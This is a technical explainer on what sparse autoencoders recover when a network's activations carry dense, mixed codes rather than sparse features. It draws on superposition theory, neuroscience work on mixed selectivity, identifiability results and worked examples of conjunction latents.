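# What sparse autoencoders return when neural activations are dense, mixed codes

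## Sparse dictionaries, superposition and mixed selectivity

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to break that activity into parts a person can name. It is trained to reproduce its input using one wide hidden layer, in which only a few units respond to any given input. Researchers hope that each hidden unit will come to stand for one thing the larger network represents, such as Korean text or the mention of a dog. SAEs are a standard tool of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain neural networks by analyzing their internal computation.

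The use of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) is based on the assumption that the network under study tracks a great many variables, few of which are active at once. Neuroscientists often instead model a population of neurons as carrying a modest number of variables, each of which has some value at every moment, with single neurons responding to mixtures of them. An SAE trained on such a population will still return a list of hidden units, and many of them may be easy to name, but it is much less obvious what the list describes. Working that out requires some definitions from both fields.

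### From activations to a dictionary

When a language model processes a token (a word or a piece of one), each layer produces a list of numbers, which can be treated as a vector $x$ with $n$ entries, or a point in $n$-dimensional space. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) studied a one-layer transformer in which $n$ was 512, one entry per neuron. The entries were hard to interpret individually. One neuron, for example, responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call a neuron that responds to unrelated inputs like these polysemantic.

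Bricken and colleagues looked for directions in the space instead, and tried to write each activation vector as a weighted sum of a few of them. An SAE finds the directions and the weights together:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here $f(x)$ holds the activations of $M$ hidden units, called latents. Each latent has an encoder direction (a row of $W_{\text{enc}}$), which detects a pattern in $x$, and a decoder direction (a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$), which is added to the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ in proportion to the latent's activation. The function $\sigma$ sets most activations to zero. The simplest choice is a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The decoder directions are called atoms, and together they form a dictionary of width $M$. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072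 atoms on 8 billion activation vectors.

Many papers call the latents "features", which is a little unfortunate because it assumes that they match variables the network represents, and whether they do is the question here. Below, a feature is a variable that the studied network represents, and a latent is whatever the SAE learned.

Training minimises a reconstruction error plus a charge for activity:

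$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda\, S(f(x))$$

The coefficient $\lambda$ sets the relative weight of the two terms, which conflict because, for a given training method and width, a sparser SAE generally reconstructs less accurately. The most direct choice for $S$ is L0, the number of latents active on the input, but L0 changes only in whole steps, so it provides no useful gradient for training. Early SAEs usually replaced it with L1, the sum of the latents' absolute activations.

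The L1 penalty makes latent activations too small. Suppose $x$ is exactly $a$ times one atom of length one, and the matching latent has activation $f$. The loss $(a-f)^2 + \lambda f$ is lowest at $f = a - \lambda/2$, so the activation falls short of $a$ however clearly the atom is present. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) describes how shrinking the encoder weights and enlarging the decoder weights to match lowers the penalty without changing the reconstruction or the number of active latents. Researchers usually prevent this by holding every decoder direction at length one.

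Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, dropped the penalty altogether. Their TopK SAE keeps the $k$ largest latents on each input, zeroes the rest, and trains on reconstruction error alone, so the experimenter picks L0 directly. Rajamanoharan and colleagues took another route with JumpReLU, which gives each latent its own learned threshold $\theta$:

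$$\text{JumpReLU}_\theta(u) = u\,H(u-\theta)$$

$H$ is one for positive arguments and zero for negative ones. Suppose a latent's input $u$ is 2 when its feature is present and 0.3 when it is absent. An ordinary ReLU is active in both cases. Lowering the bias by 0.5 removes the false activation but also reduces the true one to 1.5. JumpReLU with $\theta = 0.5$ returns 2 when the feature is present and 0 when it is absent. The JumpReLU SAE trains with L0 itself as the penalty. A small change in the threshold almost never alters the loss on a single input, but the average loss over many inputs changes smoothly with the threshold, and training estimates that slope from the inputs for which $u$ is close to $\theta$.

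These schemes all constrain which latents are active, but not the width of the dictionary. Gao and colleagues note in a footnote that an infinitely wide SAE with $k = 1$ could reconstruct every activation perfectly by keeping one atom for each point in the space, yet reveal no structure. Reconstruction also becomes trivial as $k$ approaches the dimension of the layer. Good reconstruction from few latents is therefore weak evidence that the network works with few active variables. Real SAEs fall between these extremes, and their reconstructions are far from perfect. When Gao and colleagues replaced one layer's activity in GPT-4 with the output of a 16-million-latent SAE, the model predicted only as well as they would expect from a model trained with 10% of the compute. We can't tell from this result alone whether the SAE was too small or the sparse description was wrong.

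### Superposition as the reason for sparsity

Behind the loss function stands a model of where activations come from:

$$x = Az$$

The vector $z$ lists the values of $d$ features, each column of the matrix $A$ is the direction of one feature, and only a few entries of $z$ differ from zero on any input. The number of features $d$ is larger than $n$, the number of dimensions. If this is right, the SAE's atoms are estimates of the columns of $A$ and its latents are estimates of $z$. (Sparsity alone does not guarantee that only one pair $A$, $z$ fits the data; that needs further conditions.)

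*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) offers an explanation, which most SAE work builds on, for why a network would store more features in a layer than the layer has dimensions. The paper calls this superposition. The features lie along overlapping directions, so one active feature looks like a slight activation of its neighbours. If features are rarely active together, though, this interference is rare and mostly small, and a nonlinear readout can filter much of it out.

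They tested this on small networks that compress a list of synthetic features through a narrow layer and reconstruct it with a ReLU. Each feature was zero with some fixed probability and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1. With five features, two dimensions and no sparsity, the network stored the two most important features at right angles and dropped the other three, much as principal component analysis would. As features became sparser, networks began to store the less important ones too, first in antipodal pairs, where two features point in exactly opposite directions.

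An antipodal pair is small enough to work through by hand, and Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the subject, do so. Take two independent features, each equal to 1 with probability $p$ and otherwise 0, and store both in a single number, $h = z_1 - z_2$. To read them back, take the positive part of $h$ as $z_1$ and the positive part of $-h$ as $z_2$. This is exact unless both features are active, when they cancel and the readout reports neither. The share of each feature's variance that the readout recovers is

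$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{p}{1-p}$$

which gives 0.99 at $p = 0.01$, 0.89 at $p = 0.1$, and nothing at all at $p = 0.5$. The best linear readout recovers exactly half of the variance whatever $p$ is, so beyond $p = 1/3$ the linear readout wins. A similar thing happens with three features at 120 degrees to each other in a plane. A ReLU readout recovers any one of them perfectly if it is active alone. When all three are active with equal strength their directions sum to zero, and no readout of any kind can tell that input from an empty one.

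Superposition is useful only in a particular regime, which *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) describes as having far fewer active features than neurons and far fewer neurons than features. The argument for SAEs starts from this need for sparse features. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) proposes that it may therefore be possible to recover a network's features by finding directions whose sparse combinations reconstruct the activations, a task mathematicians already knew as sparse dictionary learning.

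This is a reasonable bet, but it depends on the features being sparse. Bricken and colleagues support that assumption with an old hypothesis that the natural variables of the world are mostly sparse, and with a few known examples from language models. They take no position on whether models are in some deep sense composed of such features or whether the features are only a convenient description after the fact. A layer that carries twenty variables, all of them informative on every input, also satisfies $x = Az$, but $A$ has fewer columns than the layer has dimensions, and $z$ has almost no zeros. Shi and colleagues note that an SAE can return a reconstruction for such a layer too.

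### Pure, linear mixed and nonlinear mixed selectivity

Neuroscience approaches the same populations from the side of the single unit. Show an animal, or a network, objects that vary in colour and shape. Let $c$ be 1 for blue and 0 for red, and let $s$ be 1 for a square and 0 for a triangle. Leaving out a constant baseline, a unit's response is

$$r = a\cdot c + b\cdot s + g\cdot c\cdot s$$

A unit has pure selectivity if it responds to only one variable, so $g = 0$ and exactly one of $a$ and $b$ is nonzero. It has linear mixed selectivity if $a$ and $b$ are both nonzero and $g = 0$, so colour and shape each shift the response and the shifts add. It has nonlinear mixed selectivity if $g$ is nonzero, so the effect of shape depends on the colour.

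| Unit | a, b, g | Blue square | Blue triangle | Red square | Red triangle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure, for colour | 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Linear mixed | 1, 1, 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Nonlinear mixed, conjunction | 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Nonlinear mixed, one property without the other | 1, 1, −2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The coefficient $g$ can be calculated from a row of the table by subtracting the effect of shape among red objects from its effect among blue ones. With real, noisy recordings, the same comparison requires a statistical test. Papers define "pure" and "mixed" selectivity differently, which is worth checking before comparing them. Johnston, Palmer and Freedman (2020), in *Nonlinear mixed selectivity supports reliable neural computation*, count additive mixing as "pure", while Vaccari, Diomedi and colleagues (2022), in *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the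 era of population-level approaches*, use "mixed selectivity" only for the nonlinear kind.

*Distributed processing of color and form in the visual cortex* (Rentzeperis, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2014) reviews recordings that showed no correlation between a cell's selectivity for colour and its selectivity for orientation. If early visual cortex handled colour and shape in strictly separate cells, as was long the standard view, the correlation would be negative. Some of the monkey data the paper discusses fit a model in which a neuron multiplies a response to colour by a response to form and adds the product, an interaction term like the one above, to its average response.

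Rigotti and colleagues (2013) popularised the term "mixed selectivity" in an analysis of recordings from the prefrontal cortex of monkeys during a task in which they had to remember sequences of objects. Single neurons responded to varied and apparently disordered mixtures of the task's variables. A decoder could still read every task-relevant variable from the population, even after the analysts removed each neuron's selectivity to that variable. The population's responses were high-dimensional, but the dimensionality collapsed on trials where the monkeys made errors. Shi and colleagues note that the recorded population reached the maximum estimated dimension only after the analysts enlarged it by resampling, although a simulated population of pure units with matched noise stayed below the maximum.

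Interaction terms raise dimensionality for a geometric reason. Collect the responses of all units into one vector per object:

$$\mathbf{r}(c,s) = \mathbf{r}_0 + c\,\mathbf{u} + s\,\mathbf{v} + cs\,\mathbf{w}$$

If every unit is pure or linearly mixed, $\mathbf{w}$ is zero and the responses to the four objects sit at the corners of a parallelogram, which lies in a plane however many neurons the population contains. Blue square and red triangle are at opposite corners, so their midpoint is also the midpoint of the other two objects, and no linear readout can separate "blue square or red triangle" from the rest. If $\mathbf{w}$ points out of the plane, one corner leaves it, the four points span three dimensions, and a linear readout can separate any grouping of the objects from the rest.

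The gap grows quickly with the number of variables. For $K$ variables with $m$ values each, purely additive units span at most $K(m-1)$ dimensions around the mean, while unrestricted interactions allow up to $m^K - 1$, given enough neurons. With six variables of ten values each, the maximum is 54 dimensions for additive units and 999,999 with interactions.

Whether a brain or a network benefits from mixing depends on the task. Johnston and colleagues calculate that nonlinear mixing often leads to orders of magnitude fewer decoding errors for the same number of spikes. But Shi and colleagues summarise an analysis by Orhan and Ma (2015) in which a kind of averaging between stimuli made it harder to recover each stimulus separately, and did more damage than halving the neurons' gain would. Dang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity in the Dorsolateral Prefrontal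 than Posterior Parietal*, found nonlinear mixing in more prefrontal than parietal neurons in macaques performing a working memory task.

### Three meanings of "dense"

Mixed selectivity, dense codes and the failure of SAEs are separate phenomena. They are easy to confuse because "dense" can describe neurons, the variables behind them, or the latents of an SAE.

Activity is dense when many neurons respond to each input, whereas a code is dense when most of the underlying variables take informative values on most inputs. For example, a visible object always has a colour and a shape, but "this text is in Korean" is false for nearly all inputs. Shi and colleagues observe that the population-coding studies give every task variable a value on every trial, while toy models of superposition leave most features at zero.

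A dense latent is one that fires on a large share of tokens, usually more than 10%. In SAEs with about 131,000 latents, Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that fewer than 0.06% of the latents, or fewer than 80, fired on more than 10% of tokens. JumpReLU and TopK SAEs tended to have more dense latents than Gated SAEs, an earlier design, on activations from the same model. The number of dense latents therefore depends partly on the SAE, so it can't be read as a direct count of the network's dense variables.

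Dense activity is entirely compatible with sparse features. Take a layer of 512 neurons that stores 10,000 features along random directions, with three features active on some input. Neuron $j$ then has the activation

$$x_j = \sum_i A_{ji}\, z_i$$

and since a random direction has hardly any zero entries, practically all 512 neurons respond. Across a dataset each neuron responds to thousands of unrelated features. Now replace the 10,000 rare features with twenty variables that are always informative. The formula for neuron $j$ is the same, with twenty terms in the sum. An experimenter who varies two of the variables while recording this neuron will find $r = a\cdot c + b\cdot s$ in both layers and call it linear mixed selectivity in both.

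Neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. Shi and colleagues take two features that each lie along one neuron and rotate the pair by 45 degrees. Each neuron then responds to both features, but the feature directions are still at right angles and the code has lost no information. Bricken and colleagues describe another route, through the training objective. In their example, a network has one on-off neuron and four equally common, mutually exclusive features, each of which predicts a different next token. The average loss is about 0.8 if the neuron fires for one feature and about 0.7 if it fires for two, so training favours a polysemantic neuron.

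An interaction between colour and shape at a single neuron does not establish whether the layer's representation is linear either. A ReLU applied to the additive sum $c + s - 1$ outputs 1 for a blue square and 0 for everything else, so a threshold alone can turn additive inputs into a conjunction. A network might also represent "blue square" as a separate feature with its own column in $A$. Neurons that overlap with that column would show a nonzero $g$ for colour and shape, yet the layer would still satisfy $x = Az$ once the list of features includes the combination. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge that whether a representation is linear depends on what one takes the features to be.

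Conversely, a code built from conjunctions can have sparse or dense activity. Johnston and colleagues define codes by their order $O$, the number of variables that each unit combines, with one unit for every possible combination of $O$ values. For six variables with ten values each, a code of order one needs 60 units, of which 6 are active for any stimulus. An order-two code needs 1,500 units, with 15 active, and an order-six code needs a million, with only one active. They then rotate the order-six code so that each stimulus becomes a random pattern in which almost every neuron is active. The rotation changes how individual neurons respond but preserves the distances between stimuli and the dimensionality of the code.

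A sparse code therefore differs from a dense one in how the variables in $z$ behave jointly, and no one observes $z$ directly. The choice of variables is also partly up to the analyst. A colour with ten equally common values can be treated as one variable that is always on, or as ten variables ("blue", "red" and so on) that are each on a tenth of the time. Vaccari and colleagues raise a related worry about neurons, that a cell may seem pure only because the experiment tested too few variables, and that "selective" may mean only that the experimenter regards a compound variable as one variable.

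Training an SAE involves a choice of this kind, and four patterns in the resulting dictionaries bear on whether the choice reflects the network or the method. In feature splitting, several specific latents in a larger SAE replace one latent in a smaller SAE. In feature absorption, a general latent, such as one for blue, fails to fire on blue squares because a more specific latent represents that direction instead. Dense latents fire on a large share of tokens even though training encourages sparsity. A conjunction latent fires only for a combination, such as a blue square, that separate latents for "blue" and "square" could also have described.

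## What the sparsity objective prefers when the code is dense

An SAE can recover a network's features only if the activations distinguish the dictionary of those features from others that would reconstruct the same data. Sparse codes often meet this condition, but whether dense codes do depends on how their variables are distributed. Even when a dense code's dictionary is recoverable in principle, the sparsity objective can favour the wrong one.

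### When a sparse code determines its own dictionary

In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) start from the model $x = Az$ with $M$ features, of which at most $K$ are active on any input. Feature activations are never negative, and the columns of $A$ have length one. They also assume one condition on the directions and one on the data.

The condition on the directions is a lower restricted isometry property. For every vector $v$ with at most $2K$ nonzero entries,

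$$\lVert Av \rVert_2 \ge \gamma \lVert v \rVert_2$$

where $\gamma$ is a fixed number between 0 and 1. Suppose two different codes, each with $K$ active features, produced the same activation. Their difference would have at most $2K$ nonzero entries and $A$ would send it to zero, which the inequality forbids. So each activation has only one $K$-sparse code in $A$. In high dimensions this is not much to ask. For a fixed $K$, random directions satisfy it with high probability even when there are vastly more of them than dimensions.

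The data must be rich, meaning that for any $K$ features, the codes of all inputs that use no other features must not fit inside a finite number of lower-dimensional subspaces. In practice, every set of $K$ features must occur together in some inputs, and their strengths must vary separately across those inputs.

Theorem 1 of Peng and colleagues compares $A$ with other dictionaries that also reconstruct every activation exactly and satisfy the same isometry condition. It shows that none of them has a lower maximum L0 than $A$, however many atoms it has. Any with fewer atoms than $A$ has at least twice the maximum L0, and any with the same size and the same maximum L0 is identical to $A$, except possibly for the order of its atoms.

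The core of the proof is a matter of intersecting subspaces. Inputs that use a given set of $K$ features fill a $K$-dimensional subspace, and finitely many smaller subspaces can't cover it. A rival with the same L0 must therefore span the whole of it with one set of $K$ atoms. Two sets of features with exactly one feature in common span subspaces that meet in a line, namely the direction of the shared feature. The rival's two sets of atoms must meet in the same line, so the rival has an atom there too. (Rivals with fewer atoms need a separate argument, which matches the atoms of the two dictionaries to each other.)

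Peng and colleagues illustrate the pressure towards separate atoms with a person who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day and coins the word "sidewalktree". The word saves space until the person needs to describe a tree on its own, which now takes "sidewalktree" plus a correction for the missing sidewalk. If the tree and the sidewalk always appeared together, the word would always save space.

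A dense code breaks the sparsity premise, and it can do so in two ways. If a layer has more features than dimensions, and the number of active features $K$ is more than half the number of dimensions, then any $2K$ columns are linearly dependent and the isometry condition cannot hold. If the layer instead has twenty always-active variables in 512 dimensions, their directions can easily be independent, but there is only one set of active features. That set spans one twenty-dimensional subspace, so there is no second subspace to intersect it with, and many other sets of twenty directions span the same subspace.

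Variables with a few fixed values also break richness, because a finite set of codes always fits on a finite set of lines. Each of the four objects in the colour and shape example needs two active atoms in a factored dictionary ("blue" and "square") but only one in a composed dictionary ("blue square"), so the composed dictionary has a lower L0. Theorem 1 rules out such a rival for rich data, but it doesn't apply here because each object is either fully blue or fully red, never both.

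Other guarantees depend on much the same premises. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, base theirs on compressed sensing, the theory of reconstructing sparse signals from few measurements, and assume that the underlying variables are sparse. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, ask when separate training runs must agree. One of their conditions is that two inputs sometimes share exactly one active atom and sometimes share none, which never happens when atoms are always on.

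Nelson and colleagues also prove that agreement on the dictionary does not guarantee agreement on the codes. This can happen with the composed dictionary. Suppose a layer adds up the directions of all the properties in a scene. A blue square next to a red triangle then produces the same activation as a blue triangle next to a red square, so two SAEs with identical atoms could describe that activation with entirely different pairs of latents.

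### Gaussian variables have no preferred axes

At the opposite extreme from a rich sparse code, let every variable in $z$ be active on every input, with independent standard Gaussian values. Let $R$ be any rotation. Since $Rz$ has the same distribution as $z$,

$$ARz \;\text{ has the same distribution as }\; Az$$

and the dictionaries $A$ and $AR$ generate exactly the same data. The distribution of $x$ depends on $A$ only through its covariance $AA^\top$, and $(AR)(AR)^\top = AA^\top$. Forré (2026), in *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis*, stresses that this is a genuine ambiguity and not a weakness of the available proofs. No architecture, penalty or amount of data gets around it, so no method can recover $A$ from the activations alone.

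An object's size and brightness can also be described by (size + brightness)/√2 and (size − brightness)/√2, which are the original variables rotated by 45 degrees. If size and brightness are independent Gaussians with equal variance, so are the rotated variables, and someone who recorded only the activations could not tell which pair the network's designer had in mind. *Nonparametric Evaluation of Noisy ICA Solutions* (2024) gives this rotation as the reason classical factor models with Gaussian factors are hard to interpret.

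An SAE trained on such data still returns a dictionary. If the columns of $A$ are perpendicular, then rotating the whole SAE within their subspace, encoder and decoder together, leaves its expected loss unchanged. Whatever latents one training run finds, there is a continuous family of others that are exactly as good. (If the columns overlap, the data have more variance in some directions than in others, and the SAE may settle on those. They are the principal components of the data, and they need not be the columns of $A$.)

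### Independence can identify what sparsity misses

The Gaussian is a special case. If the variables are independent and at most one of them is Gaussian, independent component analysis (ICA) can recover $A$ up to the order, sign and scale of its columns, even if none of the variables is sparse. A mixture of independent variables is closer to Gaussian than the variables themselves, so ICA looks for the directions along which the data are least Gaussian.

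One common measure of this is excess kurtosis, which is zero for a Gaussian, positive for distributions with heavy tails and negative for flat or two-valued ones. For a mixture $y = z_1\cos\theta + z_2\sin\theta$ of two independent variables with variance one,

$$\kappa(y) = \kappa(z_1)\cos^4\theta + \kappa(z_2)\sin^4\theta$$

A variable that takes the values +1 and −1 equally often has $\kappa = -2$. In the direction halfway between the axes of two such variables, the kurtosis is only −1, so kurtosis is furthest from zero along the true axes.

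An L1 objective favours heavy tails specifically, rather than any departure from a Gaussian. Minimising L1 amounts to assuming a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and heavy tails. *Learning Bijective Feature Maps for Linear ICA* (2020) notes that the choice of nonlinearity in classical ICA likewise assumes either heavier or lighter tails than a Gaussian for the sources. The Laplace assumption is reasonable for sparse features but may be backwards for dense variables, as a calculation with two variables on perpendicular directions shows.

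| Distribution (variance one) | Excess kurtosis | Mean L1, true axes | Mean L1, axes rotated 45° |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 or −1 | −2 | 2.00 | 1.41 |
| Uniform | −1.2 | 1.73 | 1.63 |
| Gaussian | 0 | 1.60 | 1.60 |
| Laplace | 3 | 1.41 | 1.50 |

The true axes give a lower L1 than the rotated axes for Laplace variables, but a higher one for uniform and two-valued variables, even though ICA could have found the true axes in those cases. An SAE's activations can't be negative, so it gives each axis two atoms, one for each direction, but this doesn't change the L1 totals.

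In the top row, when both variables are +1 or −1, exactly one of the rotated coordinates is nonzero, and the four ends of the two rotated axes correspond to the four combinations of values. Minimizing L1 therefore replaces separate features for "blue" and "square" with a single feature for "blue square".

A code can be sparse in this sense even when most of its variables are active. *Local Identifiability of $l_1$-minimization Dictionary Learning* (Wu and Yu, 2015) studies coefficients that are zero with probability $1-p$ and Gaussian otherwise, in dictionaries with as many atoms as dimensions. If the atoms are perpendicular, the true dictionary is a local minimum of the expected L1 for every $p$ below 1, but not at $p = 1$. Even with 99% of the coefficients active, the occasional zeros give the distribution a positive excess kurtosis, $3(1-p)/p$, which is enough to keep the true dictionary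 a local minimum.

It is a fragile guarantee, though. Suppose every pair of atoms has inner product $\mu$, and exactly $s$ of $K$ coefficients are active. Wu and Yu's condition becomes

$$\sqrt{s}\,|\mu| < 1 - \frac{s-1}{K-1}$$

With 100 atoms, this permits an overlap of 0.43 when 5 are active, 0.07 when 50 are active, and 0.01 when 90 are active. The result also assumes noiseless data and concerns local minima, so a better dictionary may exist elsewhere.

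ICA also has a weakness here because it assumes the variables are independent. Colour and shape may be correlated in the data, and a layer with nonlinear mixed selectivity adds a term that depends on both. Suppose colour and shape are each coded as +1 or −1, and the layer represents colour, shape and their product along three perpendicular directions with equal strength. The four objects then sit at the corners of a regular tetrahedron. Any two of the three variables are independent, but together they determine the third. The geometry is the same for all three, so it gives no reason to treat colour as more basic than the product, which records whether colour matches shape.

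### The price of a conjunction

The two-variable calculation generalises. Let a layer carry $r$ independent binary variables, each contributing +1 or −1 times its own unit direction, with all the directions perpendicular. Divide the variables into blocks of $b$, and give the dictionary one atom for every combination of values within a block. A block's contribution to the activation has length $\sqrt{b}$, so an atom of length one needs an activation of $\sqrt{b}$ to reproduce it. Exactly one atom per block is active, which gives

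$$\text{atoms} = \frac{r}{b}\,2^b, \qquad \text{L0} = \frac{r}{b}, \qquad \text{L1} = \frac{r}{\sqrt{b}}$$

For 50 variables the costs are as follows, and every row reconstructs the data perfectly.

| Variables per block | Atoms | L0 | L1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (factored) | 100 | 50 | 50.0 |
| 2 | 100 | 25 | 35.4 |
| 5 | 320 | 10 | 22.4 |
| 10 | 5,120 | 5 | 15.8 |
| 50 | about 10¹⁵ | 1 | 7.1 |

In the row for pairs, the composed dictionary has four atoms for each of 25 pairs, or 100 in total. Two atoms for each of 50 variables also make 100, so composing pairs halves L0 without widening the dictionary. Larger blocks need a wider dictionary, but it is still small compared with real SAEs, which often have tens of thousands of latents.

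The atom counts depend slightly on how the SAE uses its bias. If the bias absorbs one value of each variable, the factored dictionary needs only 50 atoms and has an average L0 of 25. If it absorbs one value of each block of five variables, the block dictionary needs 310 atoms and has an average L0 of 9.7. Pairing variables, which added no atoms before, now requires 75 atoms and gives an L0 of about 19. Composition therefore still lowers L0, but by using a wider dictionary.

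The encoder can also detect each combination. Projecting the activation onto the atom for one combination in a block gives $\sqrt{b}$ if all the values match and at most $(b-2)/\sqrt{b}$ if any differ. A ReLU whose bias subtracts the lower number is active only for the right combination, and scaling the encoder weights by $b/2$ gives the required activation. The gap between the two numbers is $2/\sqrt{b}$, which shrinks as the block grows. This calculation ignores noise, which makes large conjunctions harder to detect.

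How strongly the objective favors atoms that mix variables depends on the L0 it permits. A TopK SAE with $k = 10$ and one atom per value can reproduce only 10 of the 50 variables on each input, or 20% of the variance. With 320 atoms, one for each combination of values in a block of five variables, it reproduces everything. With $k = 50$, the factored dictionary already reconstructs every input perfectly, so training on reconstruction error alone doesn't favor mixed atoms over it. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) reports that SAEs mix correlated features when L0 is set too low or too high, and concludes that most SAEs in use have too low an L0. The binary variables here are independent, so mixing doesn't require correlation when the code is dense.

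These calculations describe optimal dictionaries, which training may not find. They predict that if a layer carries dense binary variables and L0 is kept low, a larger dictionary should contain larger conjunctions. Each additional variable per block requires slightly less than doubling the width. For rich sparse data, Theorem 1 rules out using extra width to gain sparsity in this way, and Peng and colleagues predict that wider dictionaries keep the common features and add rarer ones. Their experiments on two embedding models largely support this prediction.

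Whether an SAE favours conjunctions depends, however, on how many properties are active at once. Suppose there are two lists of nine properties, with three from each list present at a time. A composed dictionary has 81 atoms, one for each pair of properties across the lists, and nine of its latents fire on every input. A factored dictionary has 18 atoms, and six of its latents fire. With $k$ properties active in each list, the composed dictionary has an L0 of $k^2$ and the factored one has an L0 of $2k$. The composed dictionary is therefore sparser at $k = 1$, which is the case of one colour and one shape, equally sparse at $k = 2$, and less sparse for larger $k$.

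This counterexample works for L0 but not for L1. Each pair atom has an activation of $\sqrt{2}/k$, so the composed dictionary has an L1 of $\sqrt{2}\,k$, which is lower than the factored dictionary's $2k$ for every $k$. The count of $k^2$ also assumes that a pair's latent fires whenever both of its properties are present. Someone choosing the codes by hand could pair each of the three properties from one list with a different one of the three from the other and use only three atoms. An SAE's encoder has no obvious way to do this, because it computes each latent's input in a single linear step and can't easily coordinate the matching.

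Strengths that vary from input to input protect better against pair atoms. A pair atom adds equal amounts of both its properties, so when the total strengths of the two lists differ, no combination of pair atoms reproduces the activation exactly. This is the richness condition again. Conjunctions incur the lowest sparsity penalty when the variables are categorical.

### Variation that a sparse code leaves out

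Composition needs a manageable number of combinations. When a subspace contains many small, continuous variations, the cheapest option can be to leave most of them out. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, analyse a case in which a dense variation of this kind occurs together with one stable cue. They have in mind text in which a model reasons step by step. Such text can vary endlessly in wording and structure but often contains a telltale word such as "wait". They write the activation as

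$$h = a\,v_1 + b\,g$$

where $v_1$ is the direction of the cue and $g$ is Gaussian noise spread evenly over $q$ other directions, with an expected squared length of one. They then give the SAE every advantage. The dictionary already consists of the correct perpendicular directions, and the code minimises squared error plus $\lambda$ times L1 exactly.

With perpendicular atoms, the L1 penalty shrinks each coordinate by the familiar $\lambda/2$ and sets anything smaller to zero. The cue loses $\lambda/2$ once. The dense part has a typical size of only $b/\sqrt{q}$ in each direction, so as $q$ grows nearly all of it falls below the threshold. Ma and colleagues show that the expected squared length that survives is at most

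$$b^2\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{q}}{2b}$$

When $a = b = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.5$, the threshold is 0.25 and the cue keeps an activation of 0.75. The share of the dense part's energy that survives, calculated exactly, is 15% when the dense part has 16 dimensions, 0.24% when it has 100, and less than a millionth when it has 400. The three cases differ only in the number of directions over which the same total energy is spread.

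Ma and colleagues prove a similar result for TopK activations and describe the model as motivation for experiments, which seems about right. The dictionary is fixed in advance, whereas a real SAE could learn atoms that point between the axes. This would not help much in high dimensions, because the number of atoms needed to cover all directions to a given accuracy grows exponentially with the dimension. A smaller $\lambda$ would help. The theorem does not establish which side of the threshold real activations are on.

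Their experiments find latents whose behaviour is consistent with the argument. In 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, they selected latents that responded more to reasoning than to other text. Between 45% and 90% of these latents, depending on the combination, became active when a few of the tokens that activate them most strongly were inserted into text without reasoning. These latents evidently track cues, but the same result could occur without any suppression of dense variation if the cues were simply correlated with reasoning in the selection data.

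A dense code can also lose information before the SAE sees it, if the layer has more features than dimensions. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, derive a closed-form solution for SAEs in this setting. They simplify the SAE by removing the biases and the L1 penalty and using the same weights for the encoder and the decoder. When the overlapping features form antipodal pairs or regular polygons, one of the optimal encoders is the transpose of $A$, and the latents are

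$$f(x) = \sigma(A^\top A z)$$

In one of their examples, three features share two dimensions. The first has its own axis, and the other two point in opposite directions along the second axis. If the true strengths are 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, the activation is (0.5, 0.2) and the latents are 0.5, 0.2 and 0. The strongest feature now ranks second, and the third is missing. The reconstruction is still perfect because the activation contains only the difference between the two opposed features, so no reconstruction score could reveal the mistake.

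In another example, three features lie in a plane at 120 degrees to each other, with strengths of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. The latents are 0.3, 0 and 0, so the reconstruction is slightly off. A more flexible encoder could make it exact with 0.4, 0.2 and 0, which preserves the ranking but gets all three strengths wrong. Adding the same amount to all three features leaves the activation unchanged, so their values can't be determined without an assumption about $z$.

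Cui and colleagues prove that the same solution recovers every feature as the probability of a feature being active goes to zero, and that it is then the only solution if the SAE has exactly as many latents as features. In that limit, practically every input with an active feature has just one. This is much stricter than the condition in Peng and colleagues' theorem, which allows $K$ active features. The difference is partly due to the encoder, since Theorem 1 is about whether a correct code exists and is unique, while Cui and colleagues ask what a single linear step followed by a threshold returns. They propose giving less weight in the loss to dimensions where many features overlap, which improves recovery in their experiments but can't restore what the layer has already cancelled.

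### What each encoder assumes about geometry

The encoder also limits which inputs a latent can pick out, whatever the penalty. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) describes SAE encoders as a linear map followed by a projection onto a set of permitted codes. ReLU permits any code with no negative entries, and TopK also requires that at most $k$ entries be nonzero. The set of permitted codes determines the shape of the region in which a latent is active.

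With ReLU and JumpReLU, each latent is active on one side of a flat boundary, so it can match a concept exactly only if a linear boundary separates that concept from everything else. With TopK, a latent is active where its value is among the $k$ largest, and these regions are made of pyramids around the origin. TopK can therefore separate concepts only if they differ in direction. Fixing $k$ also assumes that every concept occupies the same number of dimensions. Hindupur and colleagues argue that real representations violate both kinds of assumption. For example, the days of the week lie around a circle in two dimensions, while other concepts need only one.

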